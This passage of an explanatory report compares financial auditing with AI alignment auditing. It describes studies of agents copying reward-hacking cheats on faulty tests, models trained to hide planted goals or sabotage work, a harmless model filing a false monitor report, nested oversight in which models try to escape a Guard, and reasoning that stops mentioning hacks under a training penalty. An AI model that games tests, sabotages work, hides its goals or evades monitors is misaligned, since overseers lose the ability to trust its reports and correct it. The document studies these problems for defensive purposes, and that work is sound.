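Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the number of independent votes above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The best single model did at least as well as the full panel. Kohli estimates that ten people judging the same sentences would have provided between four and six independent votes.

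Newer studies find similar patterns in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98%. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found 17 of 330 mathematics problems that every model failed, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

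Some of this overlap may be measurement error. When 67 models all give a "wrong" answer to a maths problem, the answer key may be wrong, and a single error in it would count against every model. Kohli's study used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, which may not be right for an ambiguous sentence. But the overlap was still large on the sentences that most people agreed about, so unclear questions probably explain only part of it.

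The correlation also depends heavily on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model over 62 tasks. In Kohli's study, models from the same two families had a correlation of 0.60, the highest of any pair. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts on 568 questions, the correlation was 0.74, while the typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The studies used different model versions, but an audit firm still can't apply a published correlation for two vendors' models to lease contracts. None of these studies used audit work, so a firm has to measure the correlation on its own documents.

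### Whether models favour their own work

A model may also be too generous when it checks a memo written by another model from the same family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families made 9,312 choices between pairs of answers. No model judged its own answers, but judges from each family still gave their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges gave them.

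Familiarity may explain much of this. The judges could predict text from their own model family more easily, and controlling for that reduced the effect by 61%. An auditor's tool could therefore rate a memo as slightly more convincing because a related model wrote it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when authorship was hidden. Removing the scoring guide didn't weaken the effect, and earlier work found it even with fully objective guides. A better checklist for the auditor's model may therefore not solve the problem.

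Other studies found less self-preference. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges slightly favoured their own model families, but a third scored its own lower. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how safely models respond to children, found no strong pattern of favouritism among its judges. Self-preference seems to be real but modest, and shared blind spots are probably the larger problem for an audit. A worse fault in Awuni and colleagues' study was that reversing the order of the two answers changed the judges' verdict in 55% of cases.

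### What makes errors less alike, and what it costs

Buying the checking model from a different vendor helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues also read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method of doing this, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation, so a firm that picks a less accurate checker for variety may gain nothing.

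Choosing models by how they behave works somewhat better than choosing by brand. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked 38 models the same 100 open-ended questions and measured how much one model's answers helped a compression program shorten another's, a sign of shared patterns. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen for low overlap gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than random groups of similar ability. The method needs no answer key, but the firm has to run five models for a fairly small improvement.

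In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a model look for defects in 110 faulty programs that had passed their visible tests. One reading caught 10.7% of them, and eight readings by the same model together caught 30%. Eight independent readings would have caught about 60%. The model's eight readings also wrongly flagged 16% of correct programs. Pooling 20 readings from three families of models caught 48% of the faulty programs but wrongly flagged 36% of the correct ones.

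A firm can also look for shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true. An auditor might ask two models, in separate questions, whether the distributor must pay for the machines if it never resells them and whether it can avoid paying in that case. If both models answer yes to both questions, they have certainly made the same error. This check takes little work, but it can't catch models that consistently misread the letter in the same way, as the three models in the example did.

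*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines the use of one model by many decision-makers, in areas such as hiring and lending, and concludes that the usual objections either fail or are not decisive. For audits, the best argument for sharing a model is accuracy. One model that misses 2% of errors would miss 20 in a thousand, while three similar models that each miss 10% could all miss the same 30. But if a company and its auditor both use the more accurate model, the auditor should count their two checks as roughly one.

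### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI systems can fail together even without shared training. Agents on the same audit may read each other's working papers, and one agent's bad habit can then spread to the rest.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly using one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could still cheat by writing code that produced the faulty test's expected answer.

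When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If three agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, all three would cheat in about 0.03% of cases. If instead the first agent cheated 7% of the time, the check accepted the cheat, and each later agent copied it 94% of the time, all three would cheat in about 6% of cases.

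Catching the cheats didn't fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if the check hadn't yet accepted the cheat, with 20% of agents still cheating, but 82% cheated despite the same warning once the check had accepted it.

Shared training gives models similar errors before they start work, so a firm can detect the similarity by testing each model separately on the same documents. Testing one agent on its own won't reveal copying, because that starts during the work. In an audit, an agent that can't find a dispatch note might record the invoice as matched anyway. If the file shows that someone accepted that record, agents working on other invoices have an example to follow. Vaid tested only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most of the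 experiments, so nobody knows how common such copying would be in audits.

Some models are much less likely than others to copy cheats. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a firm shouldn't rely on the brand either. Starting a fresh agent for each task seems to help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation cheated on 70% of new problems. Fresh agents with only their predecessors' notes cheated on 39%, not much more than the 32% among agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. But starting fresh would lose some of what an agent had learned about the client, and that knowledge is part of the reason for using agents.

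### Who checks the last checker

An audit firm worried about its AI reviewer can add a second reviewer, but then someone has to check that one too. Two well-known works address this problem in different ways.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors can rarely observe whether a hospital treats its patients well, so they tend to check the hospital's own system for monitoring quality. Hospitals respond by building systems that are easy to audit. Power argued that auditing can then become a ritual that reassures people without establishing much about the work. Auditing also doesn't remove the need for trust, because people who no longer trust the hospital have to trust its auditors.

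The three readings of the side letter fit this description well. They produce a complete and consistent file, and an inspector who examined the firm's quality system would find every control working. But Power's account interprets institutions and doesn't measure how often audits fail. Checking a system can also be the best way to find some faults, such as an AI tool that nobody tested properly.

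The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his 2007 Nobel lecture, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?" Hurwicz helped found mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. Such rules often need an enforcer, but the enforcer may be corrupt or lazy, and so may the person who watches the enforcer. Hurwicz thought this problem could be solved if someone in the chain will enforce the rules without being watched. The guardian just below that person then has a reason to behave, and so does the next one down.

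This solves a problem of motivation, but neither honesty nor a bigger fine helps if a reviewer misreads the side letter in the same way as everyone else. Ending a regress caused by shared blind spots requires information that doesn't depend on the same reading. There are three main ways to get it.

**Waiting for the outcome.** The distributor will eventually pay for the machines or send them back. Auditors learn some outcomes before they sign the audit report. If customers owed the manufacturer £20 million at the year end and have paid £15 million by March, the payments largely confirm that those debts were collectable, and auditors need a forecast only for the remaining £5 million. But many outcomes arrive too late. An error in a pension estimate may take 30 years to appear, and some misstatements are never discovered.

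Planting known errors avoids the delay, because whoever planted them already knows the right answer. "But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?" (2012), by the economist David Rahman, makes a similar proposal to have workers occasionally break the rules on instruction and to reward the monitor for reporting it. But planted errors only cover mistakes that someone has thought of, and the answer key needs checking too. When Dong reviewed the apparent false alarms on test items that were meant to be clean, some were real defects that Dong had introduced by accident.

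Dong compared a language model with ordinary software that traced each number in a scientific report back to its source. The software caught all 49 reports that were inconsistent with their sources. It caught none of the 25 in which the report and its sources all contained the same false result, while the model flagged 23 of them. In another test, on 140 faulty sets of data, fixed rules caught 92 and the model caught 65. Both missed the same 28, close to the 26 or so expected if their misses were unrelated. Pairs of language models lack this near-independence, though Dong's test used faults inserted on purpose.

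An auditor has many methods that work differently from a model, such as counting machines in a warehouse or asking a haulage company for its delivery records. These usually cost more than running another model. A different method also needs different evidence, because backdated dispatch notes will mislead ordinary software and a language model alike. Even people who work separately can make the same mistakes if they start from the same specification. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, published in 1986, in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. For a judgment such as how many customers will default, an auditor may have no truly different method.

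An auditor can also rely on people whose interests oppose the company's. Customers have a good reason to object if the company's records show them owing too much, and a lender wants to know about debts that the company would prefer to hide. Nobody has to check whether the customer is diligent, because the customer loses money by staying silent. This works only when the error harms the other party and that party can see it. A customer who owes £1 million either way doesn't care whether the company records the sale in December or January. The two sides may also collude, and if both use similar models to read their contracts, they can still miss the same errors despite their opposed interests.

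An auditor can sometimes combine these methods with little extra work. For the £5 million sale, the audit team could write to the distributor and ask how much it owes for the machines and what would happen if it never resold them. The distributor has a strong incentive to say that it owes nothing yet. Its managers also know what they agreed to, so their answer doesn't depend on how the three language models interpreted the side letter.

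## How AI systems audit other AI systems, and how well

An auditor who doubts a sale can write to the customer and ask about it, but no outside party knows what goals an AI model picked up in training. Researchers have to infer them from the model's behaviour and internal activity. An alignment audit is an investigation of this kind into a model's hidden goals or harmful tendencies. Developers now give parts of the work to auditing agents, which are AI agents built to carry out all or part of an audit.

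### What an alignment audit looks for

An alignment audit examines how a model tends to act when it could behave well or badly, whereas many other tests of AI models measure ability, such as whether a model can write working software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looks for behaviors including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and attempts to avoid shutdown. It also looks for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task but not its purpose, as the agents that cheated in Vaid's programming experiments did.

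Some tendencies appear only in particular circumstances. A model might behave normally with almost everyone but praise anything that one company's staff show it, and an auditor who never claimed to work there would see nothing wrong. Auditors therefore have to try many situations. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that generated about 2,100 transcripts of conversations. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 175 hours, and the next model would need a new set.

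Agents also make it easier to measure how well an audit works. Researchers can plant a goal in a model and ask people to find it, but each person can try only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, point out that copies of an agent can start from the same point as many times as needed. Researchers can then give the agent a new tool and measure how much more often it succeeds.

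### How an auditing agent works

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, a collaboration with a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. This version includes more than 170 scenarios.

A researcher gives Petri access to the target model and describes a situation to test, such as an AI agent that oversees a company's email and might blackmail someone to protect its goals. An auditor model plans how to stage the situation, then writes the company's emails, invents tools for the target to use and plays the other people involved. If the target tries to send an email, the auditor makes up the result. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception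 and sycophancy. A person reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Some auditing agents can also inspect the target's internal activity, which consists of very long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder breaks these numbers down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics and can help an agent form a hypothesis. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be sceptical about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. An agent that could only chat with the model identified this tendency in 1 of 16 attempts, compared with 8 of 16 for an agent that also had the autoencoder. The second agent found features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so it questioned the model about AI policy until the bias was clear.

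For its first demonstration, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Some models tried to report wrongdoing at the fictional companies where they worked, without being asked. Anthropic then changed one detail at a time to see what caused this. Models tried to report wrongdoing much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act independently. They sometimes tried to report it even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water into the sea. Each variation took a researcher only minutes, whereas building the same tests by hand would have meant writing a new set of company files for each one.

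### Human teams and the first auditing agents

Marks and co-authors (2025) describe the basic experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, a form of reward hacking, and not to reveal that goal. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it. The result was encouraging, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, a later experiment by Taylor and co-authors found that access to a model's outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

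Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, gave the model from the first experiment to an investigator agent. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity with interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was sticking with its first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

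Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 43% of the time. The many agents working together therefore did no better than four independent ones would have if someone could always recognise the right answer. Either the agents often failed for the same reasons, as similar models tend to, or the system lost some correct answers when it combined the findings.

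The team built two other agents. One writes tests for a tendency that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the tendency from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person still had to review many transcripts. With only ten behaviours in the test, its true success rate could be from about 35% to 93%.

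All three agents did useful work, but the figure of 42% may be too high. The researchers used the same hidden-goal experiment to develop the investigator and to test it, so they may have tuned it to that one problem. The investigator also sometimes lost track of a long investigation in a way that a person wouldn't.

### 56 models with planted behaviours

AuditBench, published in February 2026, is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to reveal its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

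An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it had to give ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the guesses correct.

| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a method meant to steer the target towards honesty | 22.3% |
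| Chat and the results of earlier Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat and a second model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Giving an agent more tools did not always help. The honesty method often made models admit to faults they did not have, so the agent pursued false leads. Agents with the Petri results questioned the target about a third as often as chat-only agents, and half of them used their questions to check ideas taken from Petri. They found a model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat-only agents. But they found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60. A developer would therefore learn more by running both kinds of agent separately than by giving one agent all the tools.

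Agents also failed to use good evidence. One planted behaviour was writing code that produced the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy. A tool that does well when researchers test it alone can therefore add little when an agent uses it.

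The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The hardest models had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against revealing the behaviour. No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for that group, and 9 of the 12 tools made the agent less successful.

These figures are probably too low for the best agents of late 2026, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. But most of the reported results come from auditing versions of Llama 3.3, which Meta released in 2024, and a stronger target may be harder to audit. Nobody has published a comparable result with today's strongest models as both auditor and target.

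AuditBench also can't measure how often agents raise false alarms, because all 56 of its models had a planted behaviour and the agents were told to find it. An agent could make nine wrong guesses and one right one in every run and still get a perfect score, but in a real audit someone would have to investigate all ten.

### A blind test with three saboteurs

Treutlein and colleagues tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two harmless models without that training. They made the first three by training copies of a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had learned about this work, and did not train them to hide the sabotage.

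Petri audited all five models in much the same way as Anthropic audits a model before release. Sam Bowman, a co-author who reviews the results of Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

In its own report, the auditing agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. The judge model had correctly flagged most of the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but this evidence was not visible in the summary or the average scores. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 and the rest score 3, the average is 3.06, barely higher than it would be without sabotage. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This seems a good use of a person's time, and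 quite different from approving a finished report.

One of the harmless models gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. Both generally misbehaved more than the Claude models on the market, which made the saboteurs harder to identify. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent alone would have caught all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released version of Sonnet 4.5. An automated audit therefore works best when normal models behave well enough for a bad one to stand out.

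The test included only three saboteurs, and a method that caught just 37% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The two harmless models provide even less evidence about false alarms. The test also covered only open sabotage. The researchers expect sabotage that looks like ordinary mistakes to be much harder to detect, because an auditor may have to compare a model's average performance over many tasks instead of relying on one damning transcript.

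### Planted faults and natural ones

A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises naturally in training. Sheshadri and colleagues planted faults through short, narrow training, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that develops gradually throughout training may leave more diffuse traces. The gap between 51.3% and 22.2% shows how much the method of planting matters, and nobody knows which method comes closest to a natural fault.

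Agents have also found natural faults. The agent that holds hundreds of conversations found several behaviours that Anthropic described in the Claude 4 system card, its report on the new model's abilities and risks. One was a tendency for long conversations to drift into spiritual language. Other developers' reports now include tests of natural behaviour too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but in rare cases tried to game its grading during training.

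Nobody can calculate a success rate from these discoveries, because the number of natural faults the audits missed is unknown. Financial auditors have the same problem with misstatements that are never found.

The planted faults give some idea of how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose 5% of new models have a serious hidden fault, and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 58% of faults, a model that passes still has about a 2.2% chance of having one. If it catches 22%, the chance is about 3.9%, so passing the audit hardly changes the risk. For comparison, the auditor of the manufacturer's £200 million revenue could accept missing only 10% of the misstatements that got past the company's controls.

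A positive finding is much stronger evidence. If an agent produces a transcript in which a model disables a safety monitor, a person can read it in a few minutes and decide whether it shows what the agent reported. Missing other faults or raising false alarms doesn't weaken that finding. This is the best argument for auditing agents, because they can try thousands of situations, including many that no person would have thought of, and people can check the most alarming results. Bowman's agent staged 2,100 conversations in two hours, which Bowman could not have done alone, but it needed Bowman's help to identify the saboteurs.

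### Weaker models that check stronger ones

An audit becomes harder when the target is more capable than the auditor. One proposed solution is nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted checker of an even stronger model, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often this would work.

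They treat each check as a game between a Guard, the model that does the checking, and a Houdini, the model that tries to get past it. Each gets an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength that comes from chess. If the Guard's rating in the game is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard's chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

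Engels and colleagues distinguish a model's rating in a particular game from its general ability. They assume that a model needs some minimum ability to play at all, that its rating then rises in a straight line with general ability, and that the rating stops rising once the model plays as well as the game allows. The slope may differ for Guards and Houdinis. Some games also favour one side when the two models are equally able.

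Suppose the strongest trusted model is 800 points weaker in general ability than the model that needs checking. Each extra point of ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role, and the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage. With a single check, the Houdini is ahead by 800 − 400 = 400 points. With four checks, each Houdini is only 200 points more able than its Guard, so the Guard is ahead by 200 points each time and wins 76% of the time. But all four checks have to succeed:

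0.76⁴ ≈ 33%

| Number of checks | Chance that the Guard wins each one | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

More checks make each one easier but create more opportunities to fail, and in this example four checks are best. If Guards had no advantage, a single check would be best, with a success rate of only 1%. Nested oversight therefore depends on finding ways of checking that favour the checker, such as when it only has to verify a solution that the other model had to find.

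Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other to estimate the slopes and advantages. They then calculated how often nested oversight with the best number of checks would succeed against a model 400 points more able than the first Guard.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
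| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping, in a role-play | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time in Debate, which makes its large lead over the other games less impressive. So none of the four games is very reassuring at this gap in ability, and the success rates fall further as the gap grows. Engels and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants reactors to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

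The effect of greater capability is more encouraging. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models did better as Guards but hardly any better as Houdinis. In Mafia, capability also helped Guards more than Houdinis. It helped Houdinis more only in Backdoor Code, because stronger models more often wrote a hidden fault that worked, not because Guards found their faults harder to spot.

These percentages depend on a lot of assumptions. Engels and colleagues measured single checks, then extended the fitted lines to cases where Guards and Houdinis would meet in sequence. They assumed that the lines stay straight and that each check succeeds or fails independently, though they note that errors could build up from one check to the next or partly cancel out. They used a rough measure of general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the answers they prefer. They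 also instructed ordinary models to play the Houdini, which may be a poor guide to how a model that acquired a harmful goal in training would behave. The models date from early 2025 or before. The calculation is more useful for deciding which kinds of check are worth developing than for predicting how often oversight of a 2026 model would succeed.

### Making a test look real

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas accounts stay the same when an auditor reads them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misbehaviour of the models in Petri's first demonstration, but it also tended to speculate about whether it was in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this complicates the model's results.

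Anthropic has tried to make Petri's scenarios more convincing. *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, added 70 scenarios and new measures to make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested. In a later project, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme gave the auditor instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments, so that it no longer had to invent them. In audits for reward hacking, this raised the "realism win rate", the share of comparisons in which an audit is judged more realistic, from 4.6% to 32.8%.

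The more realistic audits found about as much reward hacking as the old ones. This is mildly reassuring, because the rate should have risen if the targets behaved well only when a test looked artificial. But this result covers only reward hacking, and the improved audits still lost about two-thirds of the comparisons.

### Judge models make mistakes too

A judge model affects an audit's result by selecting which transcripts a person reads. In AuditBench, a language model also judged whether the agent had found the planted behaviour. If it tended to count failures as successes, all the success rates are too high.

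Treutlein and colleagues' work shows how much a judge's instructions matter. To confirm before the blind test that the saboteurs had learned to sabotage, they asked a model to look for any flaw that might indicate subtle sabotage. It reported some even in the harmless models' work. When they asked it to report only clear signs, such as destructive actions that could not be mistakes, it reported none in the harmless models' work. However, a judge that follows these stricter instructions will overlook sabotage that could pass for a mistake.

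The judge was one of the five models tested, and the other four were further-trained versions of it. Related models tend to share errors and favour their own family's work, so a judge from another developer would have been a useful comparison. People should also score a random sample of the transcripts the judge rated harmless, for the same reason that auditors should test some of the contracts a tool did not flag.

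Scores from different audits are hard to compare. Treutlein and colleagues warn that the absolute numbers mean little, because they depend on an arbitrary mix of scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. A score of 0.15, for example, doesn't mean that a model misbehaves 15% of the time. Scores are useful mainly for comparing models that faced the same scenarios and the same judge.

### When written reasoning stops mentioning shortcuts

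Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an auditor more evidence than the answer alone. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2025 by having GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini. They found that GPT-4o could effectively detect reward hacking, and that reading the reasoning could work far better than looking only at actions and answers. This suggests that a weaker model can oversee a stronger one, as long as the stronger model continues to state in its reasoning what it is doing.

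In October 2026 Google published evidence of how training can undermine this. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
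| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, and the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking in its solutions. At the start, 89 of the hacks would appear in its reasoning and 11 would not. At the end, there would be 126 hacks, of which 80 would appear and 46 would not. The model would be hacking more often, and the number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled. Yet an auditor who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would report a 10% improvement, and one who counted suspicious words would report a much larger one.

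Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures don't show how Gemini 4 Argon behaves. Dragan and Popa use the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy seems right, though it means leaving some alarming text unpenalised so that auditors can keep learning from it.

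The problem may extend beyond one company's accident. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Auditors can reduce their dependence on written reasoning by looking at a model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes (small programs that read this activity) that detect it while the model is running. A probe could in principle catch a shortcut that the reasoning never mentions. But developers should probably not penalise models during training for setting off the probe, since the signal might then fade, as the words did in Google's run.

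## What AI auditors of AI can and cannot borrow from financial auditing

Auditing agents and judge models do roughly what an audit team's tests do. A financial audit also depends on the auditor's independence, approved and tested tools, a file others can check, a second reviewer, outside inspection and liability. AI auditing has early versions of most of these safeguards. An outside review from October 2026 shows how developed they are.

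### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on whether its models might cause a catastrophe. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the new rating mainly on the claims that the models probably aren't very good at acting covertly, that a severe and pervasive hidden fault is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from many kinds of misbehaviour.

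Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after reading Anthropic's comments, but none altered its conclusions.

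The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

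METR could agree with the rating while doubting the tests for hidden goals, because a model that isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe can't cause one, whatever its goals. It had done something similar in May, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's previous risk report on whether models could automate research (METR, 2026). It found that the report relied on a staff survey with too few people and vague questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

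A financial auditor with so little evidence could not give a clean opinion, even if the accounts were probably right. METR's review is closer to a well-informed second opinion, which is useful if readers don't mistake it for reasonable assurance. The review's main reason for agreeing also becomes weaker as models become more capable.

METR has since gained much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have company equipment and desks and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto their findings, but it can still redact material in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.

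Three weeks later METR published two assessments based on its wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. In the other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the gaps. Its staff saw far more than the October reviewers had, but readers have to take more of the reasoning on trust.

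### Independence from people and from models

An independent AI auditor would have no financial stake in the developer and no close ties to its staff. Anthropic accepts this principle and says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would fail the test that accountants have to pass. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It takes no cash from developers for its services but accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

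People also move between the two organisations. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes leaving Anthropic in late August to join METR. The move gives METR expertise that few outsiders have. US rules also let auditors hire from their clients, but bar a former employee from auditing any period when they worked for the client. The same rule would bar Benton from reviewing the August risk report.

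Financial auditors aren't perfectly independent either, since the companies they audit pay them. METR is stricter in that respect because it refuses cash. The larger difference is that Anthropic could end the arrangement, whereas a listed company can replace its auditor but must have one. In the US, the company also has to announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor. AI developers could adopt that disclosure rule now at almost no cost.

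METR has sometimes worked without a developer's cooperation. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement, which was possible because anyone can download them. An evaluator who works this way owes the developer nothing, but can't see how the developer trains or monitors its models.

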